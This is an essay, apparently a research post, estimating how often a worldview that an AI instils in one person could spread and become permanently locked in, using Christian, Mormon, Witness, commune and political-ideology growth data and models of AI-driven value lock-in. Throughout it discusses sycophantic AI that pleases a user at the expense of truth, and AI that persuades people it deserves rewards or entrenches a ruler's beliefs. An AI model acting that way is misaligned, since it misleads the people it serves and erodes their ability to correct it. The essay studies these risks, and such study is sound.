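X concerns the whole future, so historical records can't show how often it has happened. At best, they can show how often a weaker event has happened, in which one person or a small group starts a new belief system that later wins over most of a large society or takes control of its government. Whether Christianity was bad depends on what one thinks is good, but it is a sensible first case because a handful of people in a Roman province started it without an army or government behind them, and scholars have estimated how fast it spread.

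### Christianity at 40% a decade

By AD 300, on a common estimate, about six million of the Roman Empire's 60 million people were Christian. Earlier scholars tended to assume that this took mass conversions like those in the Book of Acts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). The book's author, the sociologist Rodney Stark, thought that steady growth was enough. As Sim (2005), in *How many Jews became Christian*, explains, Stark assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and worked out that they needed to grow by about 40% a decade, or 3.4% a year:

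number of Christians = 1,000 × 1.4^t, where t is the number of decades since AD 40

| Year | Christians | Share of 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56% |

On these figures, Christians were about one person in 275 in AD 200, after 160 years of seeking converts, and the same growth rate would have been enough to make them a majority 150 years later. A Roman official in AD 200 could reasonably have expected them to stay a minor sect.

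This rate doesn't ask much of each believer. The historian Bart Ehrman, in *How Many Christians Were There*, points out that only about 3% of Christians had to convert somebody in any given year. The rate can also be turned into a reproduction number, R:

yearly growth ≈ (R − 1) ÷ average years a person remains a believer

If people stayed Christian for 30 years on average, growth of 3.4% a year would require an R of about 2, meaning that each Christian brought about two others into the religion. In a population of steady size, one of those two could be the believer's own child, so each believer would need to convert about one outsider in 30 years.

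An R of 2 is still far above anything in the data on online cascades. Early Christians had decades to reach it, whereas most of the effect of an AI's political arguments was gone within ten months. People who drop a belief that quickly would have to convert others almost immediately to reach the same R.

### What historians dispute

Ehrman reports in *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow* that specialists in early Christianity received Stark's book badly because of flaws in his reasoning and his uncritical use of ancient sources. Ehrman still considers the growth calculations by far its most significant part, but he objects to two of their assumptions. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, he calls the starting figure of 1,000 problematic, and he thinks only about twenty people believed in the resurrection at the very outset. He also considers the steady rate a simplification, since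 real growth must have gone in "peaks and valleys".

Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* describes the growth curve Ehrman prefers. The church grows by 300% a decade for its first three decades, from 20 people to between 1,000 and 1,500 by about AD 60. Growth has to slow after that, because the original rate would have produced over a billion Christians by AD 160.

The starting figure matters less than one might expect. To reach six million by AD 300, a church of 100 people in AD 40 would need to grow by 53% a decade, and a church of 10,000 by 28%. Six million is also a guess, although Ehrman says that it rests on some data and that most experts who study the question agree with it. Halving it lowers Stark's rate only from 40% to 36%.

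Small differences in the rate matter much more. If Christianity had grown by 30% a decade from Stark's starting point, it would have had 3.4 million followers in AD 350, about 6% of the empire. At 50% a decade, the projected number of followers would have exceeded the empire's entire population well before then. So even someone who knew the rate to within ten percentage points in AD 40 could not have said whether the new faith would remain a small minority or take over. Anyone trying to forecast the spread of an idea from an AI would have the same difficulty, with much less time to observe its growth.

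Stark's curve has some independent support. The papyrologist Roger Bagnall had estimated the number of Christians in Egypt from how many people in surviving papyri had Christian names, and Stark didn't know of this work when he made his calculation. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin fitted a similar curve to Bagnall's estimates. His curve, which levels off as unconverted people become scarce, came out very close to Stark's. He later found a German dissertation that listed pagan and Christian holders of high office between 324 and 455, and these figures fell close to the same curve. But the lists may not reflect what ordinary people believed, because most emperors in that period were Christians and may have preferred Christian officials.

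Turchin says that conversion to Islam in Iran and Spain followed the same kind of curve and took about three centuries. He also says that nobody yet knows why some religions keep up such growth and others don't.

### A modern comparison

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are known as Mormons, has kept detailed membership records since Joseph Smith and five other men founded it in 1830. Stark's *The Basis of Mormon Success* (1998) gives 51,839 members in 1850 and 9.4 million in 1995. That is growth of 43% a decade, similar to his estimate for the early Christians.

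The church's average growth depended a good deal on luck, and nobody could have predicted it by reading the Book of Mormon. Membership almost doubled between 1835 and 1840 but fell by 5% between 1855 and 1860. Without the people missionaries had converted in Britain, including those who had already emigrated, the church would have had fewer than 12,000 members in 1850. Stark attributes the missionaries' success partly to misery in the industrial towns, where most churches charged rent for their pews. The Mormons offered free seats and help with the journey to America, where land was plentiful.

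Growth has since slowed. The church reported about 17.5 million members at the end of 2024, an increase of about 24% a decade since 1995. After 165 years, Mormons were 37% of the population of Tonga but only about one in 600 people worldwide, so whether the church has "spread widely" depends on which population is considered.

### The religions that stayed small

No new religion of the past two centuries has become the majority faith in a large country. Mormonism and early Christianity are famous because they grew, but according to Stark, nearly every case study of a new religious movement concerned a group that had failed or soon would. Inform, a British organisation that collects information about minority religions, has had more than 4,500 religious organisations on file, and many others exist.

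He told the Baptist Standard that most fail because they grow so slowly that their founders lose heart. At the rate he calculated for early Christianity, a founder with 20 followers would have 28 after ten years and 55 after thirty. An operator who comes home from Cohen's room with a new worldview would have to persist through decades of such slow growth or gain followers much faster than the early Christians did.

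The Jehovah's Witnesses grew from 44,080 active members in 1928 to 4.95 million in 1995, roughly doubling every decade (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997, *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly*). They grew through missionary work, spending about 1.1 billion hours on it in 1994, when the movement was baptising some 300,000 people a year. That is more than 3,600 hours per baptism, and some of those baptised were probably members' children. Growth fell to 5% over five years after many Witnesses wrongly expected the world to end in 1975, but it then recovered.

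These numbers are evidence both for and against Dai's view. They show that a belief doesn't need to be irresistible, since a group can grow quickly even when almost everyone it approaches turns it away. But the group needs members who keep trying, and active American Witnesses average 17 hours of this unpaid work a month. An AI that wants only to please its user has little reason to produce a doctrine that asks for so much.

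Stark's *Why religious movements succeed or fail* (1996) lists ten conditions for success. One is that a new faith should keep much of the religion its converts already have. A Christian who becomes a Mormon adds a book to the Bible, but one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to replace it with another scripture. This condition seems to favour modest additions to existing beliefs over wholly original philosophies. That is only partly reassuring, because a sycophantic AI would tend to start from what the user already believes.

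### Communes and how long they lasted

Utopian communities are a useful comparison because they had identifiable members, a known location and often a clear end date. Many of their founders hoped to change the whole of society. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite a study of 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. None of these communes won over the country as a whole, though 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

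One explanation for the gap, developed by Stark and William Bainbridge, is that a secular commune promises a better life now, so its members can see when it has failed, whereas a religious commune can promise its main reward after death. The religious commune's leaders can also appeal to doctrine when members quarrel. If this is right, a moral philosophy that no experience could refute would have an advantage over a false theory of cancer.

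Bader and colleagues doubt that religion itself makes communes last longer. They followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000 and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival once they allowed for other factors. Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. The study covered only five years, so it can't exclude a slower effect.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, examined the rules of 83 nineteenth-century communes to test whether communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. In theory, demanding rituals and prohibitions keep out people who aren't committed. The results supported parts of this theory. An AI optimising for one person's approval seems unlikely to produce the demanding rules that might hold a group together.

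However, communes are better evidence of how long ideologies last than of how widely they spread. Many communes wanted to live apart from other people, and a belief can succeed without its believers joining a commune.

### Political ideologies

Nobody seems to have counted how many political ideologies have begun. Pamphleteers and small parties have produced many, and most left little trace, but some spread widely, sometimes quickly. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848 for a league with a few hundred members. Just over a century later, roughly a third of humanity lived under communist governments. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, and its leader became chancellor six months later.

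People can live under a government without believing in its ideology, and some Nazi voters mainly wanted jobs or order. But X concerns what powerful people believe, so a government's ideology matters more here than what its citizens privately believe.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. It lists 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths, and the essay classifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of them, though it describes its classifications as debatable. Because the list includes only atrocities, it shows how harmful some successful ideologies were but can't be used to estimate how rarely ideologies succeed.

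Cohen's choice of example therefore affects how plausible X seems. X seems slow and far-fetched when compared with the spread of Christianity. It is easier to imagine terrible values reaching the people in charge within one lifetime when the comparison is the twentieth century, because this happened more than once. But X also requires permanence, which those cases lacked.

The essay calls factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of the present, but leaves it out for methodological and practical reasons. No fanatical movement had to win power for factory farming to spread. Dai worries about a mistaken answer on whether insects matter. Such a mistake would be more like factory farming than like Nazism, so a count of violent ideologies would not include it.

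### When a few believers were enough

Stark's model treats all converts as equal, including the emperor Constantine, and still projects a Christian majority by 350. Constantine embraced Christianity around 312, when perhaps a tenth or a little more of the empire was Christian, and one of his successors made it the official religion in 380. Ehrman thinks Constantine's conversion made other people's conversions much easier. Stark's model and Ehrman's view could both be right, since imperial favour may have kept the growth rate up when it would otherwise have started to fall.

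Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC, did something similar for Buddhism. He turned to it after a bloody war of conquest, paid for monuments and had moral instructions carved on rocks and pillars across his empire. Royal support helped Buddhism spread abroad, but didn't prevent it from almost dying out in India later.

Rulers also talk to chatbots. About a tenth of humanity used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If heads of government were as likely to use it as anyone else, about twenty of them did. A ruler who adopts a belief directly from an AI satisfies the fourth condition before the belief has spread at all. But both emperors took up religions that already had many followers and trained clergy. A president with a philosophy that nobody else had heard of would first have to persuade ministers and officials, who might well think the president was mentally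 ill.

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia without first converting most of the population or its monarch. By the party's own count, it had about 24,000 members in February 1917, in an empire of well over 100 million people. It had a few hundred thousand members when it seized power that autumn, and it won about a quarter of the vote in the national election that followed. When the elected assembly met in January 1918, the Bolsheviks shut it down.

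The small number of Bolsheviks suggests that an idea can be dangerous without being popular. But Lenin had spent many years building a party for revolution, and a lost war had already brought down the old government. Cohen said that an AI in a sealed room has no incentive to give its operator the skills to take over the world. The Bolsheviks developed those skills themselves, and a person converted by an AI could do the same even if the AI had no such ambition. That convert would be no more likely to succeed than an ordinary enthusiast, though, unless the worldview happened to call for revolution.

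### Books that someone said were dictated

The closest historical parallel to Cohen's operator may be a person who receives a long text from what seems to be a wiser mind and then feels obliged to share it. In 1965, Helen Schucman, a New York psychologist, began writing down the words of what she described as an inner voice that identified itself as Jesus. A colleague typed up her notes over the next seven years, and other people did much of the publishing and teaching of *A Course in Miracles* (1976). It has sold millions of copies and has study groups in many countries. No government has adopted it, and it hasn't displaced any established religion.

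Mormonism began similarly, when Joseph Smith dictated the Book of Mormon to scribes and said he was translating an ancient record by divine power. The movement that Hong Xiuquan started in China was much more violent. Hong had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, and in the 1840s he concluded from a Christian tract that the visions he had seen during an illness were real and that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers fought the Taiping Rebellion, which killed more than 20 million people, and held a large part of southern China for years before the imperial armies defeated them.

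The tract's author wanted to make converts and didn't intend a civil war. The disaster depended on one unusual reader in a country with many desperate people. This is nearly the kind of accident Dai feared. However, other people read the same tract and did nothing remarkable.

These examples don't show how often new ideologies spread, because most people who hear dictation from a higher power are never published. They also differ from an AI conversation in that Schucman's readers could not question the voice she heard, whereas a convert's friends can question the same chatbot. If its answers to them differ from what the convert was told, the new belief could be harder to spread.

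### How much the failures can prove

Historical records overrepresent groups that survived. OpenStax's *Antebellum Communal Experiments* notes that nobody knows how many communes Americans founded before the Civil War, because so many were short-lived. Modern groups are hard to trace too. Bader and colleagues started with 550 communes from a 1995 directory. Five years later, after searching newsletters, telephone listings and the internet, they could not establish what had happened to 151 of them. An estimated 700 others had refused to be listed in the directory.

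Success looks more common than it is when failed movements are missing from the record. Scholarly fashion can make it look rarer by leading researchers to neglect successful movements. Stark and Iannaccone found that over 34 years, a leading journal on the scientific study of religion had published articles on many obscure movements but none devoted to the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had millions of members.

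Suppose the records were complete and contained no successes. If each of n new movements independently has the same chance p of taking over a large society, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures still allow at 95% confidence:

highest p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Failures, with no success | Highest rate they allow |
|---|---|
| 143, as in the study of early American communes | 2.1% |
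| 550, as in the modern directory | 0.5% |
| 4,500, roughly the number of organisations on Inform's files | 0.07% |
| 60 million | 0.000005% |

A record of 4,500 failures sets an upper limit on the success rate but doesn't give an estimate of it, because the record is compatible with a rate of one in 1,500 and also with one in a billion. The difference hardly matters for a single operator, but it matters a great deal for a widely used AI. If a million users each came away with a different new worldview, a rate of one in 1,500 would mean more than 600 takeovers. Showing that a million such worldviews carry less than a 5% risk of even one takeover would require about 60 million recorded failures and no successes, which no archive could provide.

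Some belief systems with tiny beginnings have come to dominate a large society, but the rate at which this happens depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose ten have succeeded. That is one in 450 if the attempts are 4,500 organised movements, and one in a million if they are ten million people who at some time felt they had a message for humanity. Both denominators are rough, but neither is a mistake. This is known as the reference-class problem, in which the same event belongs to many classes with different rates and the data don't determine which class to use.

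The larger class seems the right place to start for a newly convinced operator, because the operator has only a message in common with Joseph Smith. The smaller class becomes relevant once a group has a name and some members, as Spiralism did by the summer of 2025.

The past may also be a poor guide because ideas now travel faster. Turchin doubted that new technology had changed religious conversion much, since people convert through close relationships and not by reading a newspaper or a blog, though he said he might be wrong. The early Christians had no printing press and the Mormons had railways and later television, yet the two groups grew at similar rates, which gives his view some support. The Nazis' rise in four years suggests that politics is different. A chatbot that someone confides in every night for months is also more like a close friend than a newspaper, so by Turchin's reasoning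 it might convert people.

The movements described here also started small, each with a few people who knew one another. At 40% growth a decade, it takes about 205 years to get from 1,000 believers to a million. A popular AI with a consistent slant could produce a million believers directly, and there is no example of that among past movements. Saving that time would make little difference if most of the new believers lost interest within a year.

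A better reference class would be belief systems that began in AI conversations, including those that disappeared within weeks. Lopez's 115 recorded cases are a start. None led to a takeover, so the rate would be below about 2.6% if they were independent trials. But nearly all of them involved the same model and much the same belief, so for most purposes they count as one trial.

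## How a widespread belief could fix bad values for good

Dai's worst case requires a bad belief that later generations can't correct. Millions of people, including heads of government, could adopt a belief and it could still do no permanent harm, because their grandchildren might drop it. No human belief system has yet proved impossible to correct, so the worry depends on a reason to expect the future to be different.

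### An error that stops the search

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It seems to help with unfamiliar problems, such as whether insects or learning algorithms matter morally. Dai compares philosophy to a machine. If the machine were the only way to solve some very important problems, and nobody knew how to copy it, its owners would put "layers and layers of protection" around it. He suggests that protecting philosophy might mean a global agreement to stop technological progress, or AIs that take their goals from simulated humans living somewhere safe.

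He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and the gradual changes in a thinker that affect how they do both. This division helps show which errors would be hardest to undo. An operator who leaves Cohen's room with a wrong answer about insects may still change it after hearing a better argument, but one who leaves convinced that a strong feeling of insight proves an idea true will judge the better argument badly too. If enough people shared that kind of error, the search could stop before the questions were answered.

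Dai argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that competition and poor coordination make it hard to get through the arrival of advanced AI without something going wrong, and that the difficulty of philosophy makes it even harder.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* suggests that AI could be less prone than humans to the errors that would ruin nearly all of the future's value. One reason is that most philosophy needs no experiments, so an AI that thinks fast wouldn't have to wait for laboratory results. But the lack of experiments also makes it harder to detect an AI whose developers trained it to please. A commenter on Dai's post proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and acting only on conclusions that most of them accepted. Dai replied that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

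### What it takes to make values permanent

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses ancient China to illustrate older methods of entrenching values. Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others had competed for influence for centuries. The state of Qin, which favoured the Legalists, conquered its last rival in 221 BC and tried to destroy the competing schools, partly by burning their books. Suppression works only while the regime lasts and controls every place where a rival school could survive. The Qin dynasty fell after about 15 years, and Confucianism recovered.

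Confucianism then lasted much longer through institutions that reproduced themselves. Han emperors made it the official doctrine, and later dynasties chose their officials by examining them on its classic texts. Those officials helped train and select the next generation. This method needs a steady supply of recruits with a reason to learn the doctrine. The method kept Confucianism dominant, with interruptions, for most of two thousand years, though its content changed a lot. The government abolished the examinations in 1905.

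Two thousand years is still far from permanent. Suppose a dominant ideology has a 10% chance of losing its hold each century. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 1 in 38,000. The risk would have to be about 0.007% per century for the ideology to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could bring the risk down that far. Human rulers die and their successors want different things, but software can run indefinitely and its owners can copy it exactly. If a stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, correcting three independent copies by majority vote will give the wrong digit only about three times in a trillion. The owners could compare a drifting AI with the stored original and restore it. AI could also replace the soldiers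 and officials who might otherwise change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution built this way could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Somebody must first know how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals they choose, and must specify those goals well enough to cover unforeseen situations. The institution must also be powerful enough to defeat every outside threat, which it might be if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Even if the argument is correct, it establishes only that this is feasible, not that anyone would do it.

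Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea in a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the idea more carefully, but nobody can test a prediction about the next million years.

Writers also disagree about what counts as lock-in. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel defined it as a world in which one AGI makes the highest-level decisions and its values never change. MacAskill's definition also covers a set of value systems that persist together, so it would include a world where several powers each make their own values permanent. A bad belief held by one of them would then ruin only part of the future.

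AI would also shorten the time a belief has to survive without help. A doctrine that would have faded within fifty years could last indefinitely if somebody wrote it into an AI's goals in its tenth year, when it was popular.

### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Values could also become fixed without anyone planning it. Chatbots learn from what people write and prefer, people pick up ideas from chatbots, and developers train the next models on what those people then write and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop can make a whole population confident in a false belief.

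In their mathematical model, one AI and a number of users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which forms its own view by pooling the users' views. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. Let N be the total number of participants, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's view and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. The loop amplifies itself when:

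(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Everyone converges on the truth below this threshold, but Qiu and colleagues prove that above it the group almost certainly never does, even as it becomes more and more confident. With 100 users, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. All 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1 settled on a false value. The researchers note that people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee that the product exceeds 1.

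However, "false" may mean only slightly wrong. Above the threshold, early measurements dominate because they have gone through the loop the most times. The equations imply that with a product of 1.1, the group ends up about as accurate as if it had pooled everyone's measurements from some 40 rounds and then stopped learning. With a product of 4, the equivalent is about three rounds. A large group could therefore end up very close to the truth but far too confident. Moral questions may be worse, because people have no measurements to pool and the loop would mostly strengthen whatever they already believed.

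This model gives less reason to worry about a strange idea from a single conversation, because the loop entrenches views that are already common. Every user counts equally, so one convert among 100 users shifts the group's final view by only about a hundredth of the difference between the convert's view and everyone else's.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, on subjects such as population decline. In each round, these agents consulted an authority they believed was an expert, but which had formed its views from theirs. On all four subjects, opinions clustered near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one subject, the group had started out divided, with an average near the middle. The agents never received new evidence about the world, and language models may defer to authority more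 easily than people do.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. There were enough data to test three of the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend on the main measure turned downwards at all three. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

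Qiu and colleagues call these mixed results preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The study measured only what people wrote about, and a new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. OpenAI also may not have trained on these conversations, so the study depends on WildChat users resembling ChatGPT users in general. Randomised trials could distinguish between these explanations, and a company with its own chatbot would be in the best position to run them.

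### Followers who don't want to reconsider

Some belief systems could cause lock-in more directly, because their followers want it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people who are absolutely certain of their values see no point in further debate, and that people who think their opponents are evil have a reason to silence them. Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held such views for years before they took power, so the essay treats fanaticism more as a cause of totalitarian government than as a result. By its count, fanatical actors have killed 174 million people since 1800, almost 80% of them under totalitarian regimes.

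A common proposal in AI safety is that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't help with fanatics, many of whom wish they were more devout and less open to doubt. Its example is the leader of a theocratic state in 2040 who has overseen thousands of executions and gains control of a superintelligent AI. Learning that his life's work was a series of atrocities would be agony for him, so an AI acting in his interests might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead. Like the AI in Cohen's room, it would please one person at the expense of the truth, but it would also have the power to act on the outside world.

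To find out how common extreme values are, the essay's authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted people who gave all three of these answers:

- If hell doesn't exist, humans should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- The most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever.
- At least 1% of humanity deserves this.

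The share was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreement that humans should create hell correlated modestly with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

The essay warns that people answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably and may not act on their answers. The samples were also not representative, many participants contradicted themselves, and translation may have changed the questions' meaning. The figures are therefore poor estimates of how many people would build a hell if they could, but they suggest that terrible values can be fairly common without chatbots' influence. The essay speculates that AI might win people over with personalised versions of extreme ideologies, and that sycophantic AI could entrench existing ones.

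Even so, it considers fanaticism more likely to die out than to take over the world. It also describes a middle outcome, in which fanatics permanently control a small part of a future divided among several powers. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of such a division after transformative AI at 74%, though that forecast was not about fanatics.

### Why dominant creeds have not lasted

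Belief systems that once seemed permanent have split, softened or collapsed. Western Christianity divided in the sixteenth century, and neither side managed to eliminate the other. The Catholic Church condemned religious freedom in 1864 and endorsed it in 1965. China's Communist Party has kept its name and its power but dropped most of Mao's economic programme. In the early 1940s, fanatical governments ruled much of Europe and Asia. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists only three authoritarian states clearly under such rule today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

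The essay argues that fanatics have lasting disadvantages because they quarrel with potential allies, drive away talented people and reject inconvenient facts. Nazi Germany lost many of its Jewish scientists to its enemies, and its nuclear programme failed partly because the regime distrusted "Jewish physics". Open societies can notice such mistakes sooner because critics are free to point them out.

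But competition between states mainly punishes errors that make a state weaker, and a state is unlikely to lose a war because it was wrong about how to treat insects. Slavery survived for thousands of years in societies that competed with each other, and it made many slave owners rich. Abolitionists in Britain and elsewhere succeeded partly because they could publish, organise and lobby. MacAskill argues that their success was less inevitable than it now seems, and that it owed a lot to a campaign started by a small number of Quakers. Plural societies can correct moral errors, but they may take a very long time.

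According to the essay, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian and fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Stalin and Mao had milder successors, so their deaths brought some of the change that protest could not. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and advanced technology might allow a ruler to live indefinitely. History is therefore strong evidence that beliefs don't become permanent by themselves, but much weaker evidence about a world where AI has removed the usual causes of change.

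### Whether a value is bad

Calling a value bad seems to require already having a view about which values are good. A commenter in a discussion titled *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that ethical systems differ on which changes count as corruption and which count as improvement. The commenter also expects it to become harder to work out what people would have valued if AI had never existed. If so, there will be no values unaffected by AI to use for comparison.

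Near-universal agreement may not be a safer test. Around a fifth of the people surveyed in some countries seemed to favour eternal torture, which is about as clearly bad an aim as anyone could suggest.

Another way to test a value is to look at where it came from. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that question people's values by pointing to how those values evolved. A similar argument applies to Cohen's operator. The AI would have chosen the operator's worldview whether or not it was true, so the operator's conviction is not evidence for it. People can see this without a complete moral theory. But the argument doesn't show that the worldview is false, and many ordinary moral beliefs have origins that are no better.

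It may be easier to agree that people should remain able to change their minds. Anyone who thinks they might be mistaken has a reason to want this, whatever their values. But few people would want to keep reconsidering slavery, and MacAskill describes a paradox in which a society may need to make some rules permanent to stay open to moral change.

Cohen's standard avoids part of this dispute because, in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he was concerned only with values so absurd that humanity misses even a satisfactory future. To see how much this matters, suppose the future depends on ten separate moral questions, and humanity has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly. A persuasive AI then permanently entrenches the wrong answer to one of them.

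| What a good enough future requires | Chance without the entrenched error | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answers correct | 35% | 0 |
| At least eight answers correct | 93% | 77% |

One persuasive error means failure under the strict standard but a serious setback under the lenient one. Dai spoke of ideas that drastically curtail humanity's potential, so he doesn't seem to require perfection. But in his example, agents who have solved certain philosophical problems eventually control most of the universe, which is closer to the strict standard.

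The lenient standard is more plausible if people with different values can share a good future. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions that people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create a society with plenty of both. However, some moral questions may matter more than others. If insects can suffer and the future contains vast numbers of them, getting that one question wrong could make the future unsatisfactory.

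### Whether the belief causes the lock-in

A bad belief could be widespread when lock-in happens without having caused it. For any particular belief:

P(belief becomes permanent) = P(lock-in) × P(belief is dominant, if lock-in happens)

A fanatical creed can raise both factors, because its followers work to make their values permanent. The belief that insects don't matter has little effect on the chance of a lock-in. Someone else would have to cause one, perhaps a government that wanted stability and built an AI to preserve the values of the day. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening whatever people think about insects, and conversations with AI raise the chance that the belief is dominant at the time from 60% to 65%. The conversations then add half a percentage point to the risk that the belief gets locked in.

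Most people already give insects little moral weight, so the main harm a persuasive AI could do might be to prevent them from changing their minds. In that case, the most useful precaution would be to keep the AI's goals open to revision, which would protect against this and every other error.

The worldview Dai originally imagined, in which the AI deserves generous rewards, could raise the chance of lock-in without being fanatical. People who held it might also let the AI settle moral questions for them and see no need to keep the power to overrule it. The AI's reward directly favours this worldview, which makes it a more specific reason for concern than the general possibility that whatever pleases one person will also spread. But people can trust an AI and still keep the right to change their minds, and a myopic AI has no incentive to persuade them to give up that right. Lock-in would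 also require someone to build an institution that could enforce the AI's answers, and to give it enough power to resist everyone who disagreed.
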